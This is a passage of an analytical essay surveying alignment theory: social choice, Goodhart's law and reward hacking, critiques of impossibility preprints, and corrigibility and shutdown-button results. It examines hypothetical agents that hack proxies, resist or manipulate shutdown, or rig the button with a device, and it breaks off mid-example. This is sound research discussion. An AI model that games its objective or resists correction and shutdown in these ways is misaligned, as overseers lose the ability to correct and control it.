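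Any two of the conditions can hold together if the attacker can't solve every game alone. The AI can advise the defender privately, advise everybody, or say nothing. Developers already do something like advising the defender privately when they restrict a powerful model to approved users. A chatbot can also ask questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker, though a determined attacker can learn to fake the answers. The conditions are also extreme, because an AI that helps in every game except one meets the second condition if the attacker can't solve that game without help.

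Sometimes the AI can avoid the conflict by choosing carefully what to disclose. Another of their games has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If the AI reveals everything or nothing, each side wins half the time. If it reveals the situation only when knowing it helps the defender, she wins 3/4 of the time.

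But an AI that wants to help may do harm just by being present. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who can't tell which makes only a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. An AI that can prove her strength will do so when she is strong, because this prevents the attack. When the AI stays silent, the attacker can infer that she is weak and launch a major attack. Her average payoff falls to −3.5, so she would have been better off if the AI could have promised never to reveal anything.

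### Ways of settling the vote

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule uses only rankings. Suppose the three people in the laboratory also rate how strongly they feel from 0 to 10.

| | Rabbit | Synthetic | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Technician | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Manager | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Sum | 16 | 20 | 15 |
| Product | 0 | 160 | 0 |

The sums give a consistent ranking with synthetic at the top. But if the manager's feelings were twice as strong as her numbers suggest, cancelling would win with 25 points to 22 for each of the others. Adding the numbers makes sense only if a point means the same for everybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen thought that a planner may be justified in using comparisons between people, while Arrow held that they are meaningless. Arrow's view is hard to follow in practice, since almost everybody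 accepts that one person's broken leg is worse than another's mild annoyance. Where comparisons are possible, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that maximising social welfare in a setting known as linear social choice is a linear optimisation problem, which computers handle well.

Bargaining can avoid these comparisons. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. Synthetic has the largest product if the university takes the money back when the three can't agree and each of them rates that outcome at 0. Doubling the manager's numbers doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. But if the experiment is cancelled by default, the manager gets her favourite outcome when there is no agreement, so she will refuse any deal. Bargaining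 therefore tends to favour people who do well without a deal.

Weaker fairness conditions also help. The points rule broke Arrow's condition about pairs, but that condition may not be worth keeping. When the technicians moved cancelling below rabbit, they gave some evidence that they minded rabbit less, and a good rule might take this into account. Lehtinen points out in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* that Arrow's theorem has no far-reaching consequences for democracy if one of its conditions isn't acceptable.

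Not all combinations of rankings occur in practice, either. If three people are voting on how much to spend, and each likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, majority voting can't produce a circle. Morreau (2025) explains in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the options in the classic voting paradox can't be arranged along a line so that everyone's rankings fit this pattern. The same is true of the laboratory example, where the rankings have the same structure as those in the paradox.

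### Agreeing on what to avoid

The best reply to all these theorems is that avoiding catastrophe requires far less agreement than ranking every outcome does. If poisoning the water supply were a fourth option, the student, the technician and the manager would all put it last. A value function could score it 0 and the other three options 1 each, and the assistant could choose among those three at random. The choice would annoy someone, but it wouldn't kill anyone. Similarly, a system that can't rank the four worlds can still put human extinction below all of them.

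But people also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might welcome a painless extinction. If a system is powerful enough to decide how many people will ever live, even its choice among the four worlds could be catastrophic. People who care about quality would be horrified if it replaced World 1 with an enormous version of World 4, while people who add up welfare might see its refusal to do so as the loss of billions of worthwhile lives. Forbidding everything that anybody considers catastrophic won't always work, because some people may consider an action catastrophic while others consider it catastrophic not to act.

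Conflicting demands are a good reason not to let a system settle disputed questions alone, but they don't show that every possible system would have to. A system could leave those questions to people and their institutions, which handle them badly but have not so far caused human extinction. The system would then have to accept their decisions. Another proposal, *indirect normativity*, is to give the system a procedure for working out what people would want rather than a finished list of values.

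The theorems are valid, though Mishra concludes more than he proves. Their premises fit some real systems, such as a public chatbot that is trained only on people's comparisons and cannot identify its users, but developers can collect other information and restrict access. The theorems count against a value function that is right about everything, and against an adviser that is as helpful as possible to everyone who deserves help and withholds something from everyone who doesn't. None of them rules out every value function that is safe enough.

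Most of these impossibility results also stop applying if the goal is relaxed slightly to allow an unranked pair, an occasional refusal or a slightly unfair rule. Nayebi's lower bound is less sensitive to how much error is allowed. Accepting disagreements of 0.1 instead of 0.01 only halves it, whereas cutting the number of objectives from 100 to 5 makes it 20 times smaller.

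## What happens when an imperfect value function is optimised hard

A laboratory that gives its AI assistant only a few objectives will leave out things the laboratory cares about. This hardly matters with a less capable assistant, but a very capable one that values only keeping the shelves stocked might cancel the fire inspection to pay for more gloves.

This is Goodhart's law at work. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy in 1975. Universities have turned away their best applicants to look more selective. In a boat-racing video game, an AI agent that earned points for picking up bonuses went round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the course. Applied to general AI, the law becomes an argument:

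1. Any value function that people write or train is a proxy for what they want.
2. Strong optimisation drives a proxy away from its target.
3. So a strong optimiser with such a value function is unsafe.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because a proxy might diverge only slightly from its target. For it to follow, Premise 2 must be that the divergence is large enough to cause a catastrophe. The best-known theorem about proxies doesn't cover how large the divergence is.

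### When raising the proxy lowers the target

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and its target *hackable* if the proxy and target rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the score on the target. A constant proxy is unhackable because it ranks no policy above another. An *equivalent* proxy is also unhackable because it ranks all policies exactly as the target does. The interesting question is whether any other proxies are unhackable.

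Suppose a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot must pick a definite set of rooms, but it fails if the robot may choose at random. Cleaning only the attic for certain then scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while an 80% chance of cleaning the attic and the kitchen, and otherwise nothing, scores only 0.8 on the proxy but is worth 1.6 to the owner.

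The main theorem is that this always happens. Over all randomised policies, if a proxy and a target are unhackable and neither is constant, they are equivalent. (The paper's abstract says that one of the two must be constant, which overlooks the equivalent pairs.) Three outcomes are enough to see why:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proxy value | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both functions rank A above B and B above C. But B is as good as a 50/50 gamble between A and C by the true values, and as good as a 60/40 gamble by the proxy. The two functions therefore rank B and any gamble in between in opposite orders. For example, switching from a 55/45 gamble to B for certain raises the proxy from 0.55 to 0.60 but lowers the true value from 0.55 to 0.50. The simplest version of the general proof works the same way. It matches every policy with an equally good mix of the best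 and worst policies. If the matching mix for some policy differs between the two functions, they rank that policy and any mix in between in opposite orders.

Very little goes wrong in this example. A step that raises the proxy can never lower the true value by as much as 0.1, and a system that maximises the proxy reaches A, the best outcome. The theorem shows that a proxy can mislead somebody at some point, but it doesn't show by how much, or that hard optimisation ends badly.

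Leaving out bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem still holds for policies that are all close to the best by the proxy, or all nearly free of randomness. But Skalse and colleagues showed that if only finitely many policies are allowed, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the target. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, which holds only if the policies differ in more than one direction. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that isn't constant either agrees with the target or reverses it. The paper also proves a similar impossibility for systems that plan with an imperfect internal model of the world, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets in that case. The guarantee for finite sets of policies is little comfort even though real computer programs are finite, because the proxy it provides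 may differ from the target only in treating two policies as tied.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if some policy would wash no dishes and solve climate change, even though training the robot to wash dishes would not produce that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a milder definition, due to Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a reasonably accurate proxy is hackable only if maximising it yields less true reward than some reference policy. By that definition, the proxy for A, B and C isn't hackable.

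### How much can go wrong

Losses are larger when a proxy leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that people care about and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another.

Their example is a video platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and the platform starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The designers reward only the first two. If the system lowers the last two evenly to raise the first two evenly, it reaches 5, 5, 5 and 5, where the total is 20, the highest possible. Anyone watching up to this point would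 think the proxy excellent. But the system continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and the total falls to 14.1.

They prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. They also prove that the loss can be unlimited under two conditions. Lowering a missing attribute must always leave room to raise others, and no attribute may grow without limit while total value stays above a fixed level. Optimising any incomplete proxy will then push total value below any given level, provided the missing attribute can fall far enough. The loss is moderate on the platform, where the minimum is zero, but human welfare can fall far enough to meet this condition because its minimum is everybody being dead.

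This is much closer to what the pessimist needs, because it covers every incomplete proxy. It doesn't cover a proxy that includes every attribute but weights them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines that case, using proxies that rise whenever any attribute rises. Its result concerns the frontier, the states where no attribute can go up unless another comes down. When the attainable states are bounded, some proxy of this kind drives human value to or below a given level if and only if the frontier has a point with human value that low. On the video platform, a proxy that counts all four attributes but puts nearly all the weight on advertising could end near a total of 10. But the result shows only that *some* such proxy exists, whereas the theorem about missing attributes applies to every incomplete proxy.

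Another of their results sounds worse. Suppose training guarantees that the system's value function is within a small tolerance of the human one in all but a small fraction of cases. However small the tolerance and the fraction are, some value function meets this guarantee and is still catastrophic, meaning that optimising it without limit leads to the worst possible state. One example is the human value function with a very thin spike added at the worst state.

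In their railway example, two trains approach a junction, and people value the four settings of the switches at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last setting causes a crash. The system agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. In one of their models of optimisation, the probability of a state is proportional to its starting probability times e^(kg), where g is the value the system gives it and k is the system's power. If all four settings start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50.

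Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that such functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and that the function in their proof isn't particularly natural. These limits matter a great deal because, as in the example of the bridge and the lorry, whoever picks the spike has already seen the test.

The construction also shows that a better guarantee would have to rule out large errors about any single outcome. If the system's value function is never wrong by more than ε about any outcome, it overrates the outcome it picks by at most ε and underrates the best one by at most ε, so maximising it loses at most 2ε. With a maximum error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system gets within 0.02 of the best result however clever it is. The average error therefore hardly matters here compared with the worst error, but unfortunately the average is what people can estimate by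 testing.

The error also has to stay small in total over the system's whole future, not just each day, as Marklund and colleagues show. In a version of their example set in the laboratory, finishing an experiment earns 100 points but empties the shelves, which take 1,000 days to refill. The manager adds 5 points for each day the shelves are full. An assistant that finishes experiments averages about 0.1 points a day, while one that keeps the shelves full and never finishes an experiment gets 5. The manager's error is 5 points a day, which adds up to 5,000 over 1,000 days.

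### Light and heavy tails

Suppose a reward model trained on human ratings scores a chatbot's answers, and each score U is the answer's true quality V plus an error X. High scores may come from high quality or from large errors, and how much each contributes depends on how rare large errors are. Errors are *light-tailed* if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as on a bell curve, and *heavy-tailed* if they become rare more slowly than any exponential.

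Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer that scores 10 then has an expected quality of 5, and one that scores 100 has an expected quality of 50. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, with the likelihood of a large error x proportional to 1/x³, the expected quality is only about 0.3 for a score of 10 and about 0.03 for a score of 100. Very high quality is then so much rarer than a very large error that nearly all of a high score comes from error.

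Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both halves. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, raising the score an answer must exceed increases expected quality without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality returns to that of an unselected answer. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to this failure to improve on the starting point, not to a global catastrophe. A system that gains nothing from optimisation is dangerous only if the answers with huge errors are themselves harmful.

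Developers who train a chatbot against a reward model usually penalise it for moving far from the model they started with. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which compares how likely the two models are to give each answer. When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty guarantees little. A model could behave like the original 99,999 times out of 100,000 and once produce an answer that the reward model scores at a million. Its average score would rise by about 10, although it had hardly moved from the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, some policy can reach any average score while staying as close to the original as one likes.

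Researchers looked for heavy tails in two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, by scoring tens of thousands of random or computer-generated texts and by searching for texts with extreme scores. Most of the distributions looked like bell curves, and one was ambiguous. The best text the search found scored about 2.2, against 0.3 for the ordinary model. Using that text in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 while shifting the output far from the ordinary model's. So this failure doesn't seem to affect those two reward models. The result is limited because quality and error are probably not independent in practice, and later reward models may have different tails.

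Experiments with other systems confirm the general problem. According to Kwa and colleagues, Gao and others found that a chatbot's true performance starts to fall when training moves it too far from the original model. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty proxies for several simulated tasks, and that optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings. The proxies held up in the other four, although a proxy's past success is not enough reason to expect it to keep working.

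### "Safe policies have measure zero"

The strongest recent claims come from two preprints by Yao. The first, *The Alignment Trap*, starts by claiming a paradox in machine learning. People use it because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but to teach those rules they would need examples that only a complete list could supply. But people can recognise examples of good behaviour without a list, just as native speakers can recognise grammatical sentences without listing the rules of grammar.

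The central theorem concerns ReLU networks, a common type of neural network whose units output the larger of 0 and their input. According to the theorem, the parameter settings that make such a network safe with a margin ε, so that small changes to an input don't cause a catastrophe, have *measure zero* among all possible settings. A set has measure zero if one can cover it with pieces whose total size is as small as one likes.

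The theorem is false. A counterexample is a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output w·max(0, x) + b, where training adjusts w and b and an output above 1 is catastrophic. If w and b both lie between −0.4 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.8, and slightly changing the input doesn't alter that. These settings fill a square with a nonzero area of 0.64.

The error in the proof is the claim that an arbitrarily small change to a safe network can push its margin below ε. That may be true if the margin is exactly ε, but if it is 2ε, a small enough change leaves it above ε under the proof's own assumption that the margin changes continuously.

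Yao also claims to extend the result to networks that are allowed some error. The proof requires every policy that meets a loose tolerance to meet a stricter one too, but only the reverse is true. His experiment is also evidence against the claim. Of 50,000 simple policies he drew at random, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If such policies had measure zero, he should have found none.

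Even a correct theorem of this kind would prove much less than it seems to. The rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) have measure zero. If we list them and cover the first with an interval of length 1/2,000, the second with one of length 1/4,000, and so on, halving the length each time, the lengths add up to 1/1,000. By starting with a shorter interval, we can make the total as small as we like. So a point picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational. Still, every stretch of the number line contains infinitely many rational numbers, and every number that a computer stores in the usual way is rational.

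People can find something rare if they are looking for it. Very few random strings of characters are programs that correctly sort a list, but programmers write such programs every day. Yao's estimate that finding a safe network would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts assumes that developers sample networks at random.

His answer is a theorem that a typical training path will never meet the safe set. Its three axioms are that the safe set has at least two fewer dimensions than the space around it, that training starts from a point drawn at random from a smooth distribution, and that typical training paths avoid any set with so few dimensions. The third axiom is more or less the conclusion. Measure zero alone wouldn't ensure that paths miss the safe set, since a line drawn across a floor has no area and people cross it constantly. Training also doesn't follow a typical path. A marble released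 anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, a single point, because the shape of the bowl directs it there. We can't tell from the geometry whether training is directed toward the safe set in the same way.

### The rest of the trap

The theorem about checking is sounder. According to it, deciding whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. A single bad input is enough to prove a policy unsafe, but the general problem is as hard as any other in which one counterexample settles the question, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all such problems. The proof takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and builds a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input, so the policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true.

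Yao says that the difficulty remains when some error is allowed, and that society will demand no more than one failure in a billion. But for formulas with m variables, his proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. Since 2⁻³⁰ is less than one in a billion, the proof doesn't apply to that tolerance when there are 30 or more variables, and with fewer a computer can try every input. Random tests can check looser tolerances. A system that fails on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing 460 of them. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the same confidence takes about 4.6 billion tests, which is a large but not prohibitive number. Yao's better point is that a capable system searches for rare cases instead of meeting them at random, so a low average failure rate gives little assurance, for the same reason as with the spike.

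The other theorems are weaker:

| Claim in *The Alignment Trap* | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Learning to avoid a disaster with probability p takes more than 1/p real-world samples | It assumes that systems learn about disasters only by seeing them happen |
| With finite data, the expected risk of a learned policy can't fall below some positive minimum | It assumes that safe policies have measure zero and that all others carry at least this risk |
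| Safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store | The paper measures neither amount |
| Of all yes-or-no functions with m inputs, only one in 2^(2^m) is safe | It assumes that exactly one function is safe |
| Steps that increase capability generally reduce safety | The paper offers only a sketch of a reason |
| For any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all | A technique that replaces every policy with the idle one works on all of them |

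### Whole research programmes

The second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), makes a more sweeping claim. It concerns *universal approximators*, families of networks that can imitate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Its main theorem is that catastrophic failures are mathematically inevitable for any universal approximator useful on real-world tasks. Yao argues that almost all functions are full of catastrophes, that real tasks require such functions, and that a universal approximator can imitate them.

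The last step doesn't follow, because a trained network computes only one of the functions its architecture can represent. Whether that function is dangerous doesn't depend on what the same architecture could have computed with different weights.

The first step relies on a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney that supports the opposite conclusion. Whitney showed in 1955 that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has only two kinds of singularity, folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, so most points in the plane are not singular.

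The meaning of "catastrophe" also changes. For ReLU networks, the paper counts a catastrophe wherever a unit switches on or off. The output's slope changes there, but the output doesn't jump, and the result need not be harmful. By this count, over 40% of the inputs to a 100-unit network are "catastrophically unstable", and the largest network that still counts as safe has a complexity of about 0.00003. Since even a single-unit network would count as unsafe, the formula doesn't measure danger.

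The accompanying numerical theorem, that the safe share of inputs shrinks towards zero as a network grows, also has a direct counterexample. Setting all the numbers in the last layer to zero makes a network of any size give the same answer to every input, so no small change to an input can change its answer. Such a network would be useless as an assistant, but the formula does not take usefulness into account.

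Yao uses the main theorem to argue that interpretability research, automated safety checks and using AI to help with alignment are all impossible. He also dismisses constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written list of principles, and debate between AI systems. His reason each time is that anything able to do the job would itself be a universal approximator and therefore catastrophic. These conclusions fail if the main theorem does, and they wouldn't follow even if it held, because a tool can be useful without being infallible, and a short, simple program can check a formal proof.

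The paper's best evidence is adversarial examples, which are very slightly altered inputs that make a network give a wildly different answer. They are common and hard to get rid of. A strong optimiser that searches for whatever its value function rates highly may find errors of this kind, like the spike at the railway junction. But finding them in existing networks doesn't prove that every useful network must have them. Yao grants that networks can be useful because ordinary inputs rarely trigger their failures.

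### What the argument needs

The argument from Goodhart's law is valid if its second premise is strengthened from "away" to "catastrophically far", but the stronger premise isn't true in general. It fails for the outcomes A, B and C and for light-tailed errors, but holds in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model when a missing attribute can fall far enough. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established that a slight error can be catastrophic. The later results prove this for particular models, mostly by showing that a bad proxy exists.

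These theorems all assume that the target is a safe value function and describe what happens when an imitation of it is optimised, so they are not evidence that no safe value function exists. They concern specification, and also installation when training produces the imitation. Premise 1 is hard to deny if the target is everything that people value. It is less damaging if the value function only has to be safe enough, because someone can be wrong about how much advertising revenue matters and still be right that everybody should live.

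The argument is also sensitive to small changes in the plan, such as optimising less. Suppose a system correctly values 999,999 out of a million equally likely states at 0.9 and wrongly values the last one, a disaster, at 1. In the model used for the railway, it ends in the disaster about 2% of the time at k = 100 and 99.8% of the time at k = 200. Someone who knew when to stop optimising could avoid most of the risk. Quantilizers are designed to limit optimisation by choosing at random among the better options instead of taking the very best. The drawback of optimising less is that a competitor may continue to optimise harder.

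Another approach is to keep the system uncertain about its target, as Eckersley recommends. If the video platform's system assigned a 50% chance to diversity mattering and the same to well-being, it would give each of them half weight. It would end at about 6.3, 6.3, 3.2 and 3.2, for a total of 19 instead of 14.1, which is a large improvement from such a vague opinion. But this works only for attributes that somebody has thought of, and the most dangerous omission may be one that nobody has considered.

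People can also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model a person who updates it at regular intervals can gain from the robot's work, even if the robot makes the worst choices the proxy allows. On the platform, someone would notice at 5, 5, 5 and 5 that the community was starting to suffer, and would rewrite the objective. This is probably the most natural reply to Goodhart's law, since sensible managers do the same with the targets they set for people. But it requires a system that lets people rewrite its objective, and a system that is maximising the old objective has a reason to resist.

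## Whether a value function can accept correction and shutdown

A system that accepts correction doesn't need the right values from the start. On the video platform, people could step in partway through and rewrite a bad objective, provided that the system let them. If the shelf-filling assistant lets the manager switch it off and retrain it, the laboratory loses some money and a few weeks because of the assistant's odd preference. The manager can fix the problem without having foreseen it, as long as she notices it in time.

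Nearly any goal gives a system a reason to resist correction and shutdown. So it isn't obvious that any value function would make a capable system work hard but still stop when someone wants to stop it.

### Five conditions

The term "corrigible" comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who studied the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. They suppose that people have made a first attempt at stating the system's normal goal, U_N, and have a second goal, U_S, that rewards shutting down safely. The task is to combine them into one value function that meets five conditions:

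1. The system shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to make people press it.
4. It builds new systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

The third condition guards against a system that assigns high value to being shut down but can't reach the button, and so does something terrible to make people press it.

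An obvious combination is to use U_N while the button is up and U_S once it is down. Suppose the laboratory assistant expects 100 points from a normal year and would get 10 for shutting down. It then has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 1,000 points instead, it has a reason to get someone to press it. It has neither reason only if shutting down earns exactly 100 points, and that figure won't stay right for long. If the laboratory wins a large grant and a normal year becomes worth 150 points, the assistant again has a reason to keep people from pressing the button.

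### Paying a system not to care

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI watched by someone with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would simply try to take control of the detonator, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent. Soares and colleagues test a version of his method that adds a correction to U_S, which adjusts itself to whatever action a the system takes first:

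f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, a] − E[U_S | button pressed, a].

E stands for expected value. If someone presses the button, the system gets the value it would have expected if no one had pressed it. It still shuts down, and it will not give up any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely.

The method fails the fourth condition. Suppose the assistant is writing the control program for a robot arm, and an extra hour's work would make the arm stop when someone presses the shutdown button. That hour would lower the assistant's score from 100 points to 99. Under U_S, an arm that keeps swinging after shutdown scores 1,000 points less than one that stops. But the correction makes up for the full 1,000 points, so the assistant compares 99 with 100 and leaves the stop function out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however great the harm.

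It also fails the second and third conditions. Suppose the assistant gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then always mean heads, so the assistant would expect 10 points without a press, and the correction would give it 10 after a press as well. It therefore builds the device. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle a device that pressed the button after heads.

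Soares and colleagues think this second fault may be fixable if the system reasons about what its actions cause rather than what an unpressed button indicates. The first fault is harder to fix because the fourth and fifth conditions are in tension. A system that pursues U_N exactly will not spend time on a stop function that isn't part of U_N. None of this proves that the five conditions are incompatible, and the paper claims only that nobody had met them all. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to turn any goal into one that meets every condition except the fourth, and offers an extension for that one.

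### Thornley's theorems

An impossibility argument has to cover more than one method. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about a wide class of agents, including many that don't maximise expected value.

In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Say the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Each option is a *lottery*, a set of possible futures with the probability that the agent gives to each. Thornley makes six assumptions:

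- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Backward Induction*: it works out what it would do next before deciding what to do now.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: if two futures differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button, it is indifferent between them.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if it is indifferent between X and Y, moving probability from X to Y makes no difference to it.
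- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

When the agent plans ahead, it treats its options as different chances of shutdown, such as 10%, 50% or 90%. It doesn't mind interfering with the shutdown button, so it picks the option most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers. An agent that prefers to keep running will therefore always try to stop the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to shut down will always try to get it pressed.

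The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference between shutting down and carrying on. The second theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds *Completeness*, the condition that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4. It must then prefer a long life with 5 facts to the short life with 3, and the short life with 3 to a long life with 3. So for each short life, there is at most one long life that the agent finds equally good. There are 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long life. The agent is indifferent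 in at most 6 of them and cares which life it gets in at least 30.

The third theorem shows why the time and effort of interfering with the button can't be relied on to deter an agent. It again assumes Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, and that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down. It also assumes that the agent is a little patient. For example, the agent might prefer 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow to 5 today and 4 tomorrow, and prefer 5 today and 4 tomorrow to 6 today and 1 tomorrow.

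If an agent prefers finding 5 facts today and 4 tomorrow to finding 5 today and then shutting down, it must also prefer finding 4 today and 7 tomorrow to finding 5 and shutting down. It would therefore give up a fact today to be running tomorrow. If it instead prefers finding 5 and shutting down to finding 5 today and 4 tomorrow, it must also prefer that to finding 6 today and 1 tomorrow, so it would give up a fact today to be shut down tomorrow. If it is indifferent between the first two options, both conclusions hold. More patient agents will give up more facts today, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

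Thornley uses the theorems as a checklist, not as proof that agents which allow shutdown are impossible. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, developers must ensure that it violates at least one of the assumptions. Most would be poor choices to give up. An agent without Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead, and one without Better Chances would act foolishly whenever it was uncertain. He sees no way that giving up Transitivity would help. Armstrong's method gives up Option Set Independence, with the results already described. Developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but interference takes so many forms that Thornley doubts they could tell whether the dislike was general and strong enough. He therefore chose to explore giving up Completeness.

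### Gaps in the ranking

Someone may have no preference between a year in Lima and a year in Oslo, and still have none if the Lima offer improves by £50. If they were indifferent, the extra £50 would make them prefer Lima. Thornley calls their lack of preference a *preferential gap*, which Completeness rules out.

He proposes that an agent should have preferences only between futures of the same length. It would prefer 5 facts to 4 if it ran until Friday in both cases, but would have no preference between any future that ends on Friday and any that ends a month later. All 36 pairs of short and long lives would then be gaps, so the agent would have no reason to give anything up for a longer or shorter life.

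A gap leaves open what the agent will actually do. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to choose at random between lengths, an approach that Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes and criticises. The agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. One measure of success is *neutrality*, defined as

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

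where Pr(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time. The other measure is *usefulness*, the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

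Thorstad objects that this kind of usefulness can be nearly useless. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 10 in a long one. A perfectly neutral and useful agent averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 10. If the long game offers 1,000 coins, the neutral agent averages 500.5 and the ordinary agent gets 1,000. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to prison.

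Part of this drawback is unavoidable, since an agent that values extra time for collecting coins also has a reason to avoid shutdown. The drawback is harder to accept when running for longer is harmless. For example, a neutral laboratory assistant would be as likely to let its own software licence lapse as to renew it. A neutral agent also presses the button half the time, though it won't give up anything to do so.

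Thorstad also doubts that anyone needs such a remedy. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. He argues that a request to shut down is similarly evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also prefer obeying a request to defying it, so Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation fails once somebody has made one. This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a forecast. But people want a shutdown button mainly for systems that have turned out to care too little about people's wishes, and for those systems the assumption may well hold. Thorstad replies that a system that doesn't always do what people want is still a long way from one that ignores an emphatic warning and causes a catastrophe. Nobody has proved that the first kind of system would behave like the second.

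Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár, who assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that performs well in the training situations. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to some way of carrying on produces a function that fits the training just as well and favours carrying on. If there are many ways to carry on, very few of the functions favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that real systems generalise, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino one. This is enough to reject the assumption of equal likelihood, but a system can also generalise in an unintended way, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

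### A machine that isn't sure what people want

A system might also welcome correction because it doubts its own values. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or leave its off switch working and let a human decide whether to use it.

Suppose the laboratory assistant is considering a large order. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the order is worth +10 to the manager and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

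0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

If the assistant defers to a manager who never makes mistakes, she approves the order when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

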